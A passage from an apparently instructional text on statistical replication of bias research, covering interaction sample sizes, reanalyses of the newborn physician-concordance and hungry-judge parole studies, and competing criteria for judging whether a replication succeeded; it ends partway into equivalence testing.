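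Simulation is more reliable than a formula when a design combines several of these features. The team generates a few thousand artificial data sets with the assumed gap and correlations, runs the planned analysis on each, and counts how often the result is significant.

### The cost of testing interactions

An interaction is a difference between two differences. For example, the gap between white and Black names may be larger for weak résumés than for strong ones. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman explains why testing an interaction takes a larger sample. With N people split equally between two groups, and a standard deviation of σ within each, the standard error of the overall difference is 2σ/√N. An interaction compares four averages, each based on N/4 people, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√N.

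The standard error of an interaction is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times the sample. Detecting one half as large takes sixteen times the sample. In each row below, the average callback gap is 3.2 points, which a study can detect with 90% power using about 3,000 résumés in total.

| Gap for weak résumés | Gap for strong résumés | Interaction | Résumés needed to detect the interaction |
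|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 points | 2.4 points | 1.6 points | 48,000 |
| 4.8 points | 1.6 points | 3.2 points | 12,000 |
| 6.4 points | 0 | 6.4 points | 3,000 |

Gelman treats the pattern in the top row as the normal case, because an effect that holds in general usually varies only moderately between groups. This is an assumption about the subject matter, so a team with good reason to expect a larger difference between groups can plan for a smaller sample. But a study with 80% power for its overall effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. If the interaction reaches significance in such a study, the estimate is, on average, more than three times its true size.

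Replicators often need a much larger sample when they add a condition to the original design. A team might repeat the résumé experiment and also send some applications with a reference that it expects to eliminate the bias. If the gap is 3.2 points without the reference and zero with it, the interaction is 3.2 points, and the team needs about 12,000 résumés to detect it, four times as many as for the original comparison. If the reference removes only 70% of the gap, the team needs about 25,000. A team that can't send that many would do better to put its whole sample into the original comparison.

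Researchers can apply Holzmeister and colleagues' multiplier to a published interaction without adjustment, because the interaction's z already reflects its larger standard error. But many published interactions are only just significant, and replicating one of these takes a sample about six times as large as the original.

Gelman also warns that researchers can use interactions to claim success after failing to find a main effect. An interaction found this way should count only as an idea for another study, unless the researchers named the comparison in their plan and chose the sample size to test it.

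## Checking findings drawn from hospital, court and sports records

Researchers who study hospital charts, parole files or match reports can't assign people to groups at random. They usually can't choose their sample size either, because it depends on how many decisions were recorded. A second set of records from the same place can share the flaws of the first, so a team should do the easier checks before collecting new records. It can rerun the original analysis on the original data, try other defensible analyses, and look for a cause that the original researchers left out. These checks should help the team identify what the original records lacked.

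### Rerunning the original analysis

In 2020, Brad Greenwood and three colleagues published a study of 1.8 million babies born in Florida between 1992 and 2015. About 0.3% of white babies died before leaving hospital, whether their doctor was white or Black. Among Black babies, 0.9% died under white doctors and 0.4% under Black doctors. To measure what they called racial concordance, the researchers took the gap in death rates between Black and white babies under Black doctors and subtracted the same gap under white doctors, which gave −0.49 percentage points. After they allowed for the date, insurance, the babies' most common diagnoses, the hospital and the individual doctor, the figure shrank to −0.13 points, which is still about a sixth of the death rate for Black babies.

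The study received wide news coverage, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson mentioned it in a 2023 Supreme Court dissent on university admissions. It followed babies only until they left hospital. Under white doctors, 99.1% of Black babies survived, compared with 99.6% under Black doctors, so the death rate was about twice as high under white doctors. Some accounts misreported this result. A STAT newsletter item, *A major study on infant survival and physician race is called into question* (2024), said that Black infants were half as likely to survive to their first birthday under white doctors.

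Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, began by rebuilding these figures. They got the hospital records from the state agency that holds them, and Greenwood's team gave them its file on the doctors' race. Their sample was slightly larger, at 1.86 million babies, but the results were almost the same, at −0.49 points before any adjustment and −0.14 after full adjustment. They could therefore be confident that when their later analyses gave a different answer, the difference came from the analysis and not from how they had assembled the data.

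Florida's records don't give a doctor's race, so Greenwood's team had judged it from photographs found online, which it had for only about four in five doctors. Both analyses used these judgements, so any errors in them would affect both, and this check would not reveal them.

Many findings can't be checked because the data aren't available. In SCORE's reproduction study, Miske and colleagues (2026) could obtain data for only about a quarter of the papers they sampled. Even when a check reproduces the published numbers exactly, the original analysis may not have been sensible.

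### Trying other defensible analyses

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues describe how 29 teams looked for racial bias in football refereeing using the same data. The data covered about 2,000 players in the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues, and their encounters with about 3,000 referees. Each team was asked to report its result as an odds ratio. The odds of a red card are the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one, and the ratio divides the odds for the darkest-skinned players by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

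The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly triple the odds), with a median of 1.31. If the lightest-skinned players got 40 red cards in 10,000 appearances, a ratio of 1.31 would mean about 52 in the same number for the darkest-skinned players.

The teams used different statistical models and, between them, chose 21 different combinations of other player characteristics to hold constant. Some of these choices change what the analysis measures. Suppose defenders get more red cards than forwards, and darker-skinned players are more often defenders. A team that ignores position will attribute some of the extra cards to skin colour, which is closer to measuring the disparity that players experience. A team that controls for position will compare defenders with defenders, which is closer to testing whether referees are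 biased. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs about the answer did little to explain their results.

Counting 20 significant results against 9 others makes the disagreement look sharper than it was. One team could get a ratio of 1.30 with a p-value of 0.04 and another 1.27 with a p-value of 0.07, and they would be counted as disagreeing even though they found effects of almost the same size. The spread of the ratios is more informative, and most of them suggested a modest disadvantage for darker-skinned players.

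SCORE's robustness study, led by Balazs Aczel, suggests that this is fairly typical of social science. The independent analysts usually reached the same conclusion as the original study, but only about a third of their estimates fell within 0.05 standardised units of the original. Most of the reanalyses that disagreed found no clear effect, and only about 2% of all reanalyses pointed the opposite way. A published estimate from records is therefore less exact than its standard error implies, because the standard error covers only sampling error and not the variation that comes from the choice of analysis.

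A team checking a finding should list its alternative analyses before running any, and then report them all. Otherwise it can keep trying analyses until one fails to show the finding. The original researchers could have used the same method to get their result.

Analysts who share a dataset can all agree and still be wrong, because they all lack the same information. The football dataset did not describe the fouls themselves, so none of the 29 teams could have allowed for any difference in how hard darker-skinned and lighter-skinned players tackled. Records of police shootings similarly leave out encounters in which nobody fired.

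### Birth weight and newborn deaths

In the newborn study, the missing cause was a birth weight below 1,500 grams, which was in the records. Greenwood and colleagues had controlled for the 65 most common diagnoses. Such a list includes nappy rash, and its most common entry is an ordinary hospital birth without a caesarean. It does not include birth weight below 1,500 grams, because the coding system splits this into 30 separate codes, each of them rare. Yet these very small babies account for most newborn deaths. In the United States in 2007, they made up 3.3% of Black newborns and 81% of deaths among Black newborns. For white newborns, the figures were 1.2% and 66%.

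Very low birth weight raised a baby's risk of death by about 18 percentage points, whether the doctor was Black or white. It could distort the comparison only if Black and white doctors treated different shares of such babies, and they did. Borjas and VerBruggen found that 3.4% of the Black babies treated by white doctors had a very low birth weight, compared with 1.4% of those treated by Black doctors. For white babies, the shares were nearly equal, at 1.1% and 1.3%.

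The table below shows what would happen if all doctors were equally good. In this example, 18.2% of very small babies and 0.2% of other babies die, whoever treats them.

| Per 100,000 Black babies | White doctors | Black doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very low birth weight | 3,400 | 1,400 |
| Deaths among them | 619 | 255 |
| Other babies | 96,600 | 98,600 |
| Deaths among them | 193 | 197 |
| All deaths | 812 | 452 |

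Even if all doctors gave identical care, White doctors would appear to lose 360 more babies per 100,000. The actual difference was about 500 per 100,000, so the uneven distribution of very small babies could account for over 70% of it.

The general rule is known as omitted-variable bias ("bias" here means an error in an estimate, not unfair treatment). An omitted cause distorts a comparison by its effect on the outcome multiplied by how unevenly it is distributed. Let d be the extra risk of death from very low weight. Among the patients of Black doctors, let b be the share of Black babies with very low weight minus the share of white babies, and let w be the same difference among the patients of white doctors. Leaving out birth weight then shifts the concordance estimate by about

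d × (b − w).

With d at 18 points, b at 0.0016 and w at 0.0225, the shift is −0.38 points. Subtracting it from the unadjusted −0.49 leaves −0.11. There would be no distortion if the condition were not deadly or if it were evenly distributed.

Borjas and VerBruggen got much the same result from their regressions. The table shows how their estimates of the concordance effect, in percentage points, varied with the health conditions they controlled for.

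| Other controls | 65 common diagnoses | No health conditions | Very low birth weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Also date and hospital | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.06 |
| Also changes within hospitals over time, and individual doctor | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The last two estimates in the right-hand column are not statistically significant. In the bottom row, removing all 65 diagnoses hardly changed the result, whereas adding a single variable for birth weight cut it by about three quarters. Borjas and VerBruggen also ran one model with all 4,050 diagnoses in the data and another with every combination of them. Neither model showed a significant effect once the other controls were included.

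The article acknowledges a weakness in those larger models. Some diagnoses, such as an infection caught in hospital, may result from poor care, so controlling for them could hide part of the harm. Birth weight avoids this problem because nothing a doctor does after the birth can change it. A good control for this kind of study strongly predicts the outcome and was settled before the decision-maker got involved, but it need not be common.

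The original team advised caution about unrecorded causes and calculated how strong they would have to be, compared with the recorded ones, to explain the whole effect. The results ranged from 0.77 to 1.55 depending on the model, and researchers often treat a figure above 1 as reassuring. But because the figure is relative to the recorded causes, it is reassuring only if those causes are good predictors. In Borjas and VerBruggen's data, insurance and the 65 diagnoses explained 5% of the variation in deaths, while insurance and the 30 birth-weight codes explained 35%.

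The reanalysis removes the evidence for the large effect that made the study famous, but it does not rule out a smaller one. With very low birth weight and all the other controls included, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.11 percentage points in Black babies' deaths, or about one death in seven, to an increase of 0.04. The estimate also stays statistically significant, at −0.12, until the analysis compares babies within the same hospital. Black doctors may tend to work in hospitals where Black babies do better for other reasons, in which case the hospital would explain the difference, not the doctor's race.

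Greenwood shared the data for the new analysis and told STAT that his team had encouraged the work "because it's so important". He added that it was not helpful to be defensive. The original authors also say that people misread their study, according to a passage from The Economist quoted in the blog post *Correlation is not causation* (2024). They had not meant it as evidence that hospitals should match newborns to doctors by race, or that white doctors felt hostility towards Black babies. This complaint is fair for some of the coverage, but it doesn't answer the point about birth weight, which would also undermine the milder reading of the study.

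### Parole hearings before and after meals

The order in which a judge hears cases can produce a disparity between groups even if the judge pays no attention to group. If late cases do badly, any group whose cases tend to come late will do badly too. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported a very large effect of order in 1,112 rulings by eight judges on two Israeli parole boards over 50 days. A morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. Prisoners won about 65% of the rulings at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

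Danziger and colleagues suggested that deciding case after case tires judges, who then fall back on the easier option of saying no. Nearly half of the "no" decisions were postponements, which the researchers counted as refusals because the prisoner's situation stayed the same. Their explanation depends on cases early and late in a session being alike, and they argued that they were. The judge chose when to break without knowing the details of the next case, and the order depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Severity of the crime, time served and previous imprisonment showed no pattern within sessions that could explain the result.

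Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and published an objection the same year. They reported that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. They also learned that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. The original team replied that the downward trend remained after it controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that the team did not say in its reply whether the trend was still as steep.

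Lawyers are unlikely to explain the entire drop. If having a lawyer were all that mattered, the success rate at the end of a session could not fall below the rate for prisoners without one. It could fall to almost zero only if prisoners without lawyers lost nearly every time and filled nearly all of the last places in the session. But lawyers could explain a good part of a smaller decline.

Glöckner was suspicious of the effect's size. A fall from 65% to 5% equals a standardised difference of 1.96, whereas a project in which 23 laboratories tested mental depletion found one of 0.04. The original team was willing to share its data, but the people who had given it access did not allow this. So Glöckner simulated a judge who never gets tired and always decides correctly.

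In the simulation, 36% of prisoners deserve a favourable ruling, and cases arrive in random order. The only other input is the average time per ruling, which the original article reported as 7.4 minutes for favourable rulings and 5.2 for unfavourable ones. The judge works for about an hour and stops when the next case looks too long to finish in the time left. That case opens the next session.

With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to start, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Of the cases that fit, the share that are favourable is

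0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46),

or about 13%, instead of 36%. The success rate falls towards the end of the session because long cases have moved to the next one, where they raise the rate at the start. No prisoner gets a different decision because of when the judge hears the case.

The simulated judge has to guess how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that real judges had no details in advance. Glöckner replies that the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer might be enough to guess from. When the simulated judge could not guess at all, the decline disappeared. A smaller decline of roughly 15 points returned if the analysis copied two features of the original study: successive rulings were slightly correlated, and the researchers had left the last 5% of cases out of their graph. Those cases were more often long, and so more often favourable.

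Even with foresight, the simulation's success rate starts at about 45%, not 65%. The simulation also can't easily explain why the first prisoner of the day did so well, since boards seem unlikely to hold long cases over until the next morning. Glöckner concludes that planning could account for a drop of between 15 and 45 percentage points. Order may still have a real effect, though a much smaller one than the graph suggests.

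Danziger and colleagues also made a less noticed claim about ethnic bias. All eight judges were Jewish, about 30% of the prisoners were Arab, and ethnicity had no significant effect on rulings. They concluded that the judges treated prisoners equally. The estimated effect was −0.20 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.16. If 36% of Jewish prisoners succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for Arab prisoners with similar records would run from about 25% to 38%. The data are therefore compatible with both equal treatment and a serious disadvantage for Arab prisoners. Here too, unrecorded causes could have moved the estimate in either direction.

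### Collecting new records

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) added new data to the parole dispute in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collecting records of Israeli parole decisions from 2005 to 2008. They found a pattern similar to the original but weaker, in which judges refused parole more often the more cases they had heard since their last break.

This time the team addressed both objections. It analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, took the lawyers' experience into account, and checked that 11 other recorded characteristics were balanced between early and late cases. The pattern remained. The team also tested several predictions of Glöckner's explanation and found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. These results answer the objections better than the original article could, and they make a real effect of order more likely than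 it seemed in 2016.

They come from the same courts, however, with the same scheduling customs, and two of the four authors had worked on the first study. The team also had a reason to want the order to be arbitrary, because it went on to use order to estimate whether early release keeps people from returning to prison. It argues that unrecorded differences between prisoners would have to be much larger than the recorded ones to explain its results. The same kind of argument failed in the newborn study, and its value depends on how well the recorded characteristics predict parole. Meier and colleagues say they have measures of most of the factors that judges must consider by law, which is a good reason to take the argument more seriously here. A court that drew the order of its cases by lot would provide a stronger test than additional controls could.

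For newborns, too, a better comparison would help more than adjusting for more diagnoses. Greenwood and colleagues had understood from paediatricians that babies go to whichever doctor is on call, which would make the match between babies and doctors close to random. The difference between 3.4% and 1.4% shows that the match was not close to random. One possible reason is that hospitals pass the smallest babies to specialists after birth. A new study could avoid this problem by grouping babies by the doctor on duty when they were born, regardless of who treated them later. If the rota doesn't depend on the babies' health, Black and white doctors on duty should have equally sick babies on average, which researchers can check by comparing birth weights.

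Such a study would have to be very large. In Borjas and VerBruggen's full model with birth weight, the standard error was 0.039 points, even with almost 24 years of births from a populous state. That gives about a 91% chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 points, the original adjusted estimate, but only about a 38% chance of detecting an effect half that size. A study using records from a smaller state, or from only a few years, could easily miss an effect that would matter to parents. Researchers would probably have to combine records from several states, and they would need hospital rotas as well as discharge records.

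## Deciding whether a replication succeeded

Researchers don't agree on how to compare a replication's result with the original. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) cites a review that counted 50 different approaches. The approaches test different things, so the same replication can count as a success under one and a failure under another.

The two résumé experiments make a good worked example. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a callback gap of 3.2 points in favour of white names, with a standard error of 0.78. Deming and colleagues, who used other names and other jobs, found a gap of −0.4 points. Their standard error was about 0.55 if the interval Simonsohn gives is a 90% interval. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is 0.46, and none of the verdicts below change. In the formulas, b₁ and s₁ are the original estimate and its standard error, b₂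 and s₂ are those for the replication, and b₁ is positive.

### Significance in the same direction

Most large projects count a replication as a success if it finds a significant effect in the original direction, which means that

b₂ / s₂ > 1.96.

The ratio for the résumé pair is −0.73, so the replication failed. The criterion is easy to explain and works with almost any kind of analysis. It was the only one SCORE could apply to all 164 of its papers.

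Its main weakness is that the verdict depends heavily on the size of the replication. A replication that sent 1,000 résumés and found the same 3.2-point gap as the original would fail, because its p-value would be about 0.06, while one that sent 50,000 and found a gap of half a point would succeed. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) considers only replications of the same size as the original, so that replicators' budgets don't affect comparisons between literatures.

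A replication can also fail by finding the opposite effect or by finding none. The replication in which professors preferred Jennifer to John counts as a failure, but so would one in which they had no preference.

### The distance between the two estimates

Patil, Peng and Leek proposed in 2016 to check whether the new estimate falls inside a prediction interval, the range in which it should lie if both studies measured the same true effect:

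b₁ ± 1.96 × √( s₁² + s₂² ).

For the résumé pair, the 95% prediction interval runs from 1.3 to 5.1 points, and the replication's estimate of −0.4 is well outside it. The two estimates are 3.8 standard errors apart, and sampling error alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 6,000 pairs of studies.

Some projects use simpler versions, checking whether the new estimate lies in the original study's confidence interval, or whether the original estimate lies in the new study's. The résumé pair fails both checks, which are stricter because each treats one estimate as if it had no error.

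A prediction interval is not much use when the original study was small. Suppose an experiment with 127 people found a standardised difference of 0.35, just enough for significance, and the replication had 318 people. The interval runs from −0.06 to 0.76, so a replication that found no difference would pass. A replication can also fail when most people would take it as strong support for the original claim, as would happen with a résumé study that found a gap of 5.5 points.

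The formula also assumes that the true effect is the same in both studies. McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, argue that this is never exactly true in psychology. Their evidence includes Many Labs, a project in which 36 groups of participants went through the same experiments with identical materials. For the 14 effects that held up, real differences between groups accounted for 40% of the variation in results on average, and sampling error accounted for the rest. Even when McShane and colleagues compared people recruited from one website on seven different days, they found some real variation in nine of the 14 effects. It averaged 21% of the variation in results for those nine, and about 14% when the five effects with an estimate of zero are included. That is small, but these were about the closest replications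 anyone could run.

If true gaps vary between résumé studies with a standard deviation of τ, the sum under the square root grows by 2τ². A τ of about 1.1 points, a third of the original gap, would widen the interval enough to include −0.4. That much variation is plausible between studies that used different names and jobs in different years. So the prediction interval shows that the two experiments probably measured different gaps, but it doesn't show that the first one was wrong.

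### What the original study could have detected

The small-telescopes test is the one behind Simonsohn's 2.5 rule for sample sizes. The effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting is 1.52 × s₁, and the replication fails if its estimate is significantly smaller:

b₂ + 1.645 × s₂ < 1.52 × s₁.

For the résumé pair, the left side is 0.5 points and the right side is 1.2, so this replication also failed. Simonsohn adds that the original experiment would have had only 9% power to detect a gap of 0.5 points, the largest that the new interval allows.

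A replication can fail this test and still find a real effect. Suppose the original study had 50 participants, and a replication with 2,000 found a standardised difference of 0.20. That difference is highly significant, so the replication passes the first criterion. But it is well below 0.43, the limit for an original study of 50 people, so the replication fails this one. Both verdicts are reasonable, because there is a difference but the original study was too small to be good evidence for it.

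Under this criterion, unlike the others, a replication passes unless its data show that the effect is too small, so a replication with very few participants will nearly always pass.

### Bayes factors and sceptics

The replication Bayes factor, which Verhagen and Wagenmakers introduced in 2014, compares how well two hypotheses predicted the new result. Under one, the true effect is about what the original study found, give or take its standard error. Under the other, it is zero. If f(x; m, v) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the factor is approximately

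f(b₂; b₁, s₁² + s₂²) / f(b₂; 0, s₂²).

A value above 1 means the new data fit the original estimate better than they fit an effect of zero. For the résumé pair the value is about 1/1,600, so the new data fit a gap of zero about 1,600 times better than they fit the original estimate.

Unlike a p-value, the Bayes factor can support the absence of an effect. But it compares only those two hypotheses, and because of the winner's curse the truth will often lie between them. If Deming and colleagues had found a gap of 1.3 points, it would have been significantly above zero, but the Bayes factor would have been 1.3, which hardly favours either hypothesis.

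The sceptical p-value, developed by the statistician Leonhard Held, starts from an imaginary sceptic who expects the true effect to be near zero and is just sceptical enough to remain unconvinced by the original study. For the résumé experiment, the sceptic's beliefs about the true gap would be centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Combining those beliefs with the original data gives an estimated gap of 0.73 points, with a 95% interval that just touches zero. The replication succeeds if its result conflicts with what the sceptic expected. To succeed here, it would have had to find a gap of at least 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for ordinary significance.

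This makes it hard to replicate a weak original finding successfully. If the first gap had been 1.6 points, or 2.1 standard errors, a sceptic would need very little scepticism to doubt it. The sceptic could hold quite open-minded beliefs, and only a gap of about 5.1 points or more in the second study would conflict with them. A second study that found the same 1.6-point gap would therefore fail. People who distrust results just under the 0.05 threshold may like this property, but the first study of a true effect can also be weak.

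### Pooling both studies

A team can also combine the two studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise study, and count a success if the result is significant:

b = ( b₁/s₁² + b₂/s₂² ) / ( 1/s₁² + 1/s₂² ), with a standard error of 1/√( 1/s₁² + 1/s₂² ).

The pooled gap is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.7, so it is not significant. (With the smaller standard error of 0.46 for the new study, it would be 0.5 points.)

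Pooling makes sense when both studies estimate the same thing. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the average may describe neither study. A true gap of 0.8 points is 3.1 standard errors below what Bertrand and Mullainathan found and 2.2 standard errors above what Deming and colleagues found. The pooled interval is also far too narrow if the true gap varies between studies. A standard method that allows for this variation gives a pooled gap of 1.4 points and an interval from −2.2 to 4.9. Even that interval is optimistic, because two studies are too few to estimate how much the gap varies.

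A more basic problem with pooling as a test of replication is that it includes the original result in the evidence used to confirm it. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* bases its analysis on the smallest new effect that would still make the pooled result significant, which can be very small when the original result is strong. If Deming and colleagues had found a gap of zero, the pooled gap would still have been 1.1 points and significant, and the replication would have counted as a success.

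Pooling also hides whether studies agree. Alongi and colleagues illustrate this with two invented pairs of studies that test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size. In the first pair, one precise study makes this practically certain and a noisy one puts the probability at 50%. In the second pair, two noisy studies put it at 88% and 83%. The probability that the average effect exceeds the minimum is 81% for the first pair and 80% for the second. Someone who saw only those two averages would not know that the studies in the first pair pointed to quite different effects.

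### Thirteen criteria on the same papers

All of these criteria agree about the résumé pair because the two results are so far apart. A more typical case is less clear. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the median original study had a correlation of 0.25 and 206 participants, and the median replication had a correlation of 0.10 and 545 participants. The table shows how an imaginary pair with those values scores, next to the résumé pair and the share of SCORE's papers that passed.

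| Criterion | Résumé pair | Typical pair | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate is significant | Fails | Passes | 75% |
| Small telescopes | Fails | Passes | 69% |
| New estimate in the prediction interval | Fails | Passes narrowly | 51% |
| Replication Bayes factor above 1 | Fails | Passes narrowly | 50% |
| Significant in the same direction | Fails | Passes | 49% |
| Sceptical p-value | Fails | Fails | 49% |
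| New estimate in the original's confidence interval | Fails | Fails | 39% |
| Original estimate in the new confidence interval | Fails | Fails | 29% |

The typical pair of original and replication studies passes five of the eight tests, although the correlation in the replication is less than half that in the original. Reasonable criteria can therefore support calling the replication either a success or a failure.

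SCORE's other five criteria fell between these extremes. Part of the spread arose because some criteria could be used for only about two thirds of the papers, but the criteria also disagreed about individual papers. Across pairs of criteria, the median correlation between verdicts was 0.51 and the lowest was 0.20. The highest, 0.98, was between statistical significance and the replicators' own opinion of whether the finding had held up, so their opinion added almost no information beyond the p-value.

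The replication rate also depends on the criterion in other projects. McShane and colleagues report that in the 2015 psychology project, 36% of replications were significant, 39% succeeded in the replicators' opinion, 47% had a confidence interval that included the original estimate, and 68% of the pooled results were significant. Alongi and colleagues report a range of 61% to 83% for 18 experiments in economics. A claim that half of a field's findings replicate therefore needs to state the criterion used.

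A single pair of studies often contains too little information to judge whether a replication succeeded, even with the best criterion. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, calculated how the methods perform under conditions like SCORE's and found that none of them was reliable with typical sample sizes. In the typical pair above, the standard error of the difference between the two correlations is about 0.08, so the effect could shrink by more than half without the drop being statistically significant.

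Van Aert and colleagues then estimated the size of each effect from both studies together, using methods that correct for possible bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Depending on the method, they were significantly different from zero in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, compared with the 49.3% of papers that succeeded on significance. This suggests that a fair number of the failed replications tested real but small effects. The comparison is loose, however, because the combined estimates still include the original data and depend on how well the correction works.

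### Whether to give a verdict at all

Lakens thinks the variety of criteria is a sign of confusion. *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (Lakens, 2026) argues that a replication should ask the original question again with new data. If the original researchers claimed an effect because their test was significant, the replicators should check whether the same test supports the same claim. They should also check whether the size of the effect differs meaningfully, because researchers treat the size as part of the claim. The longer article behind the post, *How to analyze a replication study* (Lakens, Leach and colleagues, 2026), adds that replicators have to decide how large a difference would matter.

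Under Lakens's approach, everyone knows the rule before the data arrive, and the rule has a known rate of false positives. The approach would also stop people from choosing whichever of the thirteen criteria gives the answer they want. But it keeps the weaknesses of significance testing, including the dependence on sample size, and it gives two answers that may conflict. In the typical pair of studies, the replication's effect is significant but less than half as large as the original. Lakens's approach describes that result well, as long as nobody has to reduce it to "success" or "failure".

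In *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, Buzbas and Devezer (2026) claim that verdicts of success and failure cannot separate findings that replicate well from findings that replicate badly, however many replications there are. The title adapts Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern's older point that the difference between a significant and a non-significant result is often not itself significant.

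The argument starts from the particular participants, materials and procedures that each replication uses, which affect its chance of success. Suppose that all the replications in a series share one success rate, but that another series, with other reasonable choices, would have had a different rate. Let μ be the average rate across all the series that researchers might have run, and let ρ, a number from 0 to 1, measure how much the rate varies between them. With m replications, the observed success rate then estimates μ with a variance of

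μ(1 − μ) × ( 1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m ).

As m grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero but the second approaches ρ, so more replications of the same kind can't remove the second term. A series of m replications is equivalent to only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) exact replications. If ρ is 0.10, 100 replications are equivalent to about 9, and 274 to about 10.

Buzbas and Devezer compare a finding that replicates 80% of the time with one that replicates 20% of the time. After 50 exact replications of each, the observed rates should fall between 70% and 90% for the first and between 10% and 30% for the second. With ρ at 0.15, the ranges widen to 46% to 100% and 0% to 54%, and overlap.

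They describe a second model, in which every replication has its own success rate, drawn independently of the others. They consider this closer to what researchers really do. Here ρ drops out of the formula and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/m. But if each replication yields a single verdict, the verdicts don't show how much the rates vary, so researchers can't tell which model applies.

The mathematics is right, but the title's conclusion depends on the first model. Under the second, which is supposed to be the realistic one, 50 replications are plenty to tell 80% from 20%. Researchers can't tell from the verdicts which model applies, but they usually have some idea from the design. SCORE's papers covered unrelated topics, and different teams replicated them with their own materials. There is little reason to think that all of those replications shared one success rate that could have been quite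 different, so it is misleading to suggest that SCORE's 274 replications might be only as informative as 10.

The first model fits some bias research much better. If twenty teams repeat the résumé experiment and all of them use the names Lakisha and Jamal, anything peculiar to those two names affects all twenty results. Buzbas and Devezer's warning is sound here, and a twenty-first team should use other names.

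Buzbas and Devezer's main real example is Many Labs 4, in which 17 laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment. The original experiment found that Americans who wrote about their own death then more strongly favoured a pro-American author over an anti-American one. The effect replicated in one of the 17 laboratories. Buzbas and Devezer estimate ρ at 0.37, which makes the 17 laboratories equivalent to about 2.4 exact replications, and they conclude that nobody can infer the finding's true replication rate from the project.

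This estimate of ρ is probably too high because it treats the differences between the laboratories' results as real, although Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge that the results are noisy. The standardised effects had a standard deviation of 0.25 across laboratories, but with about 93 participants in each, sampling error alone would produce about 0.21. Most of the apparent variation could be noise, and allowing for this would roughly halve ρ.

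More importantly, whatever the replication rate may be, the same data show that the effect in these laboratories was a small fraction of the original one, if it existed at all. The average effect across the 17 laboratories was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.18. The original estimate, from 23 people, was 1.29. Buzbas and Devezer would not object to this comparison, since they say that replications remain useful for estimating how large effects are and how much they vary. Their argument is strong against reducing results to verdicts and counting the verdicts, but it gives no reason to doubt a direct comparison of the estimates.

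### Wording the result

A team should therefore report the two estimates, the difference between them and the uncertainty of each, all on the same scale. For the résumé pair, it could write:

In the first experiment, the callback rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for white names than for Black names (95% interval 1.7 to 4.7). In the second, it was 0.4 points lower for white names than for Black and Hispanic names combined (from 1.5 lower to 0.7 higher). The gaps differ by 3.6 points (1.7 to 5.5), which sampling error is unlikely to explain. The experiments also differed in their names, jobs and dates, and these data cannot show which difference mattered.

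That takes four sentences instead of one word, but it shows how large a gap the second experiment leaves open without implying that anyone has refuted the first. "Failed to replicate" would be true on all the criteria above but would omit most of this.

For the typical pair, the team could write that it found an effect in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) compared with 0.25 (0.12 to 0.37) in the original. It could add that the true effect is probably smaller than first reported, but that the two studies can't establish how much smaller. It should not call this a confirmation, because a reader would assume that the original effect size had been confirmed too.

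Alongi and colleagues prefer to report probabilities, which suit readers who care about a particular threshold. Suppose a regulator considers a gap of one point large enough to act on. If every size of gap seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that white names had an advantage of more than one point among the employers tested is 99.8% in the first experiment and 0.5% in the second. The regulator can see that the answer depends on which employers and names are relevant. These probabilities also depend on the starting assumption, so the team should state it and show how much the figures change under another reasonable one.

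If a journal or funder requires a verdict, the team should name the criterion in its preregistered plan and repeat it next to the verdict. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) examined ten studies in that field and found that only six clearly stated the basis for their verdict. One reported a successful replication without giving any basis, so readers could not check the verdict.

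## Why a finding of no bias can fail to hold

When researchers report finding no bias, they have usually found a difference that was not statistically significant. Decision-makers may have treated the groups alike. But the sample may also have been too small, participants may have guessed what the study was about, or almost nobody may have received a reply. The researchers may have measured the wrong step of a decision, or had records of only some of the people it affected. Most of these problems leave signs a reader can look for.

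### Testing whether a difference is small

A gap that is not statistically significant may be zero, or it may be large but badly measured. To support a claim that any gap is small, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap of some stated size or larger.

Before seeing the data, the researchers choose the smallest gap that would matter, δ. Once they have an estimate b with a standard error s, they check two conditions:

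(δ − b)/s > 1.645 and (b + δ)/s > 1.645.

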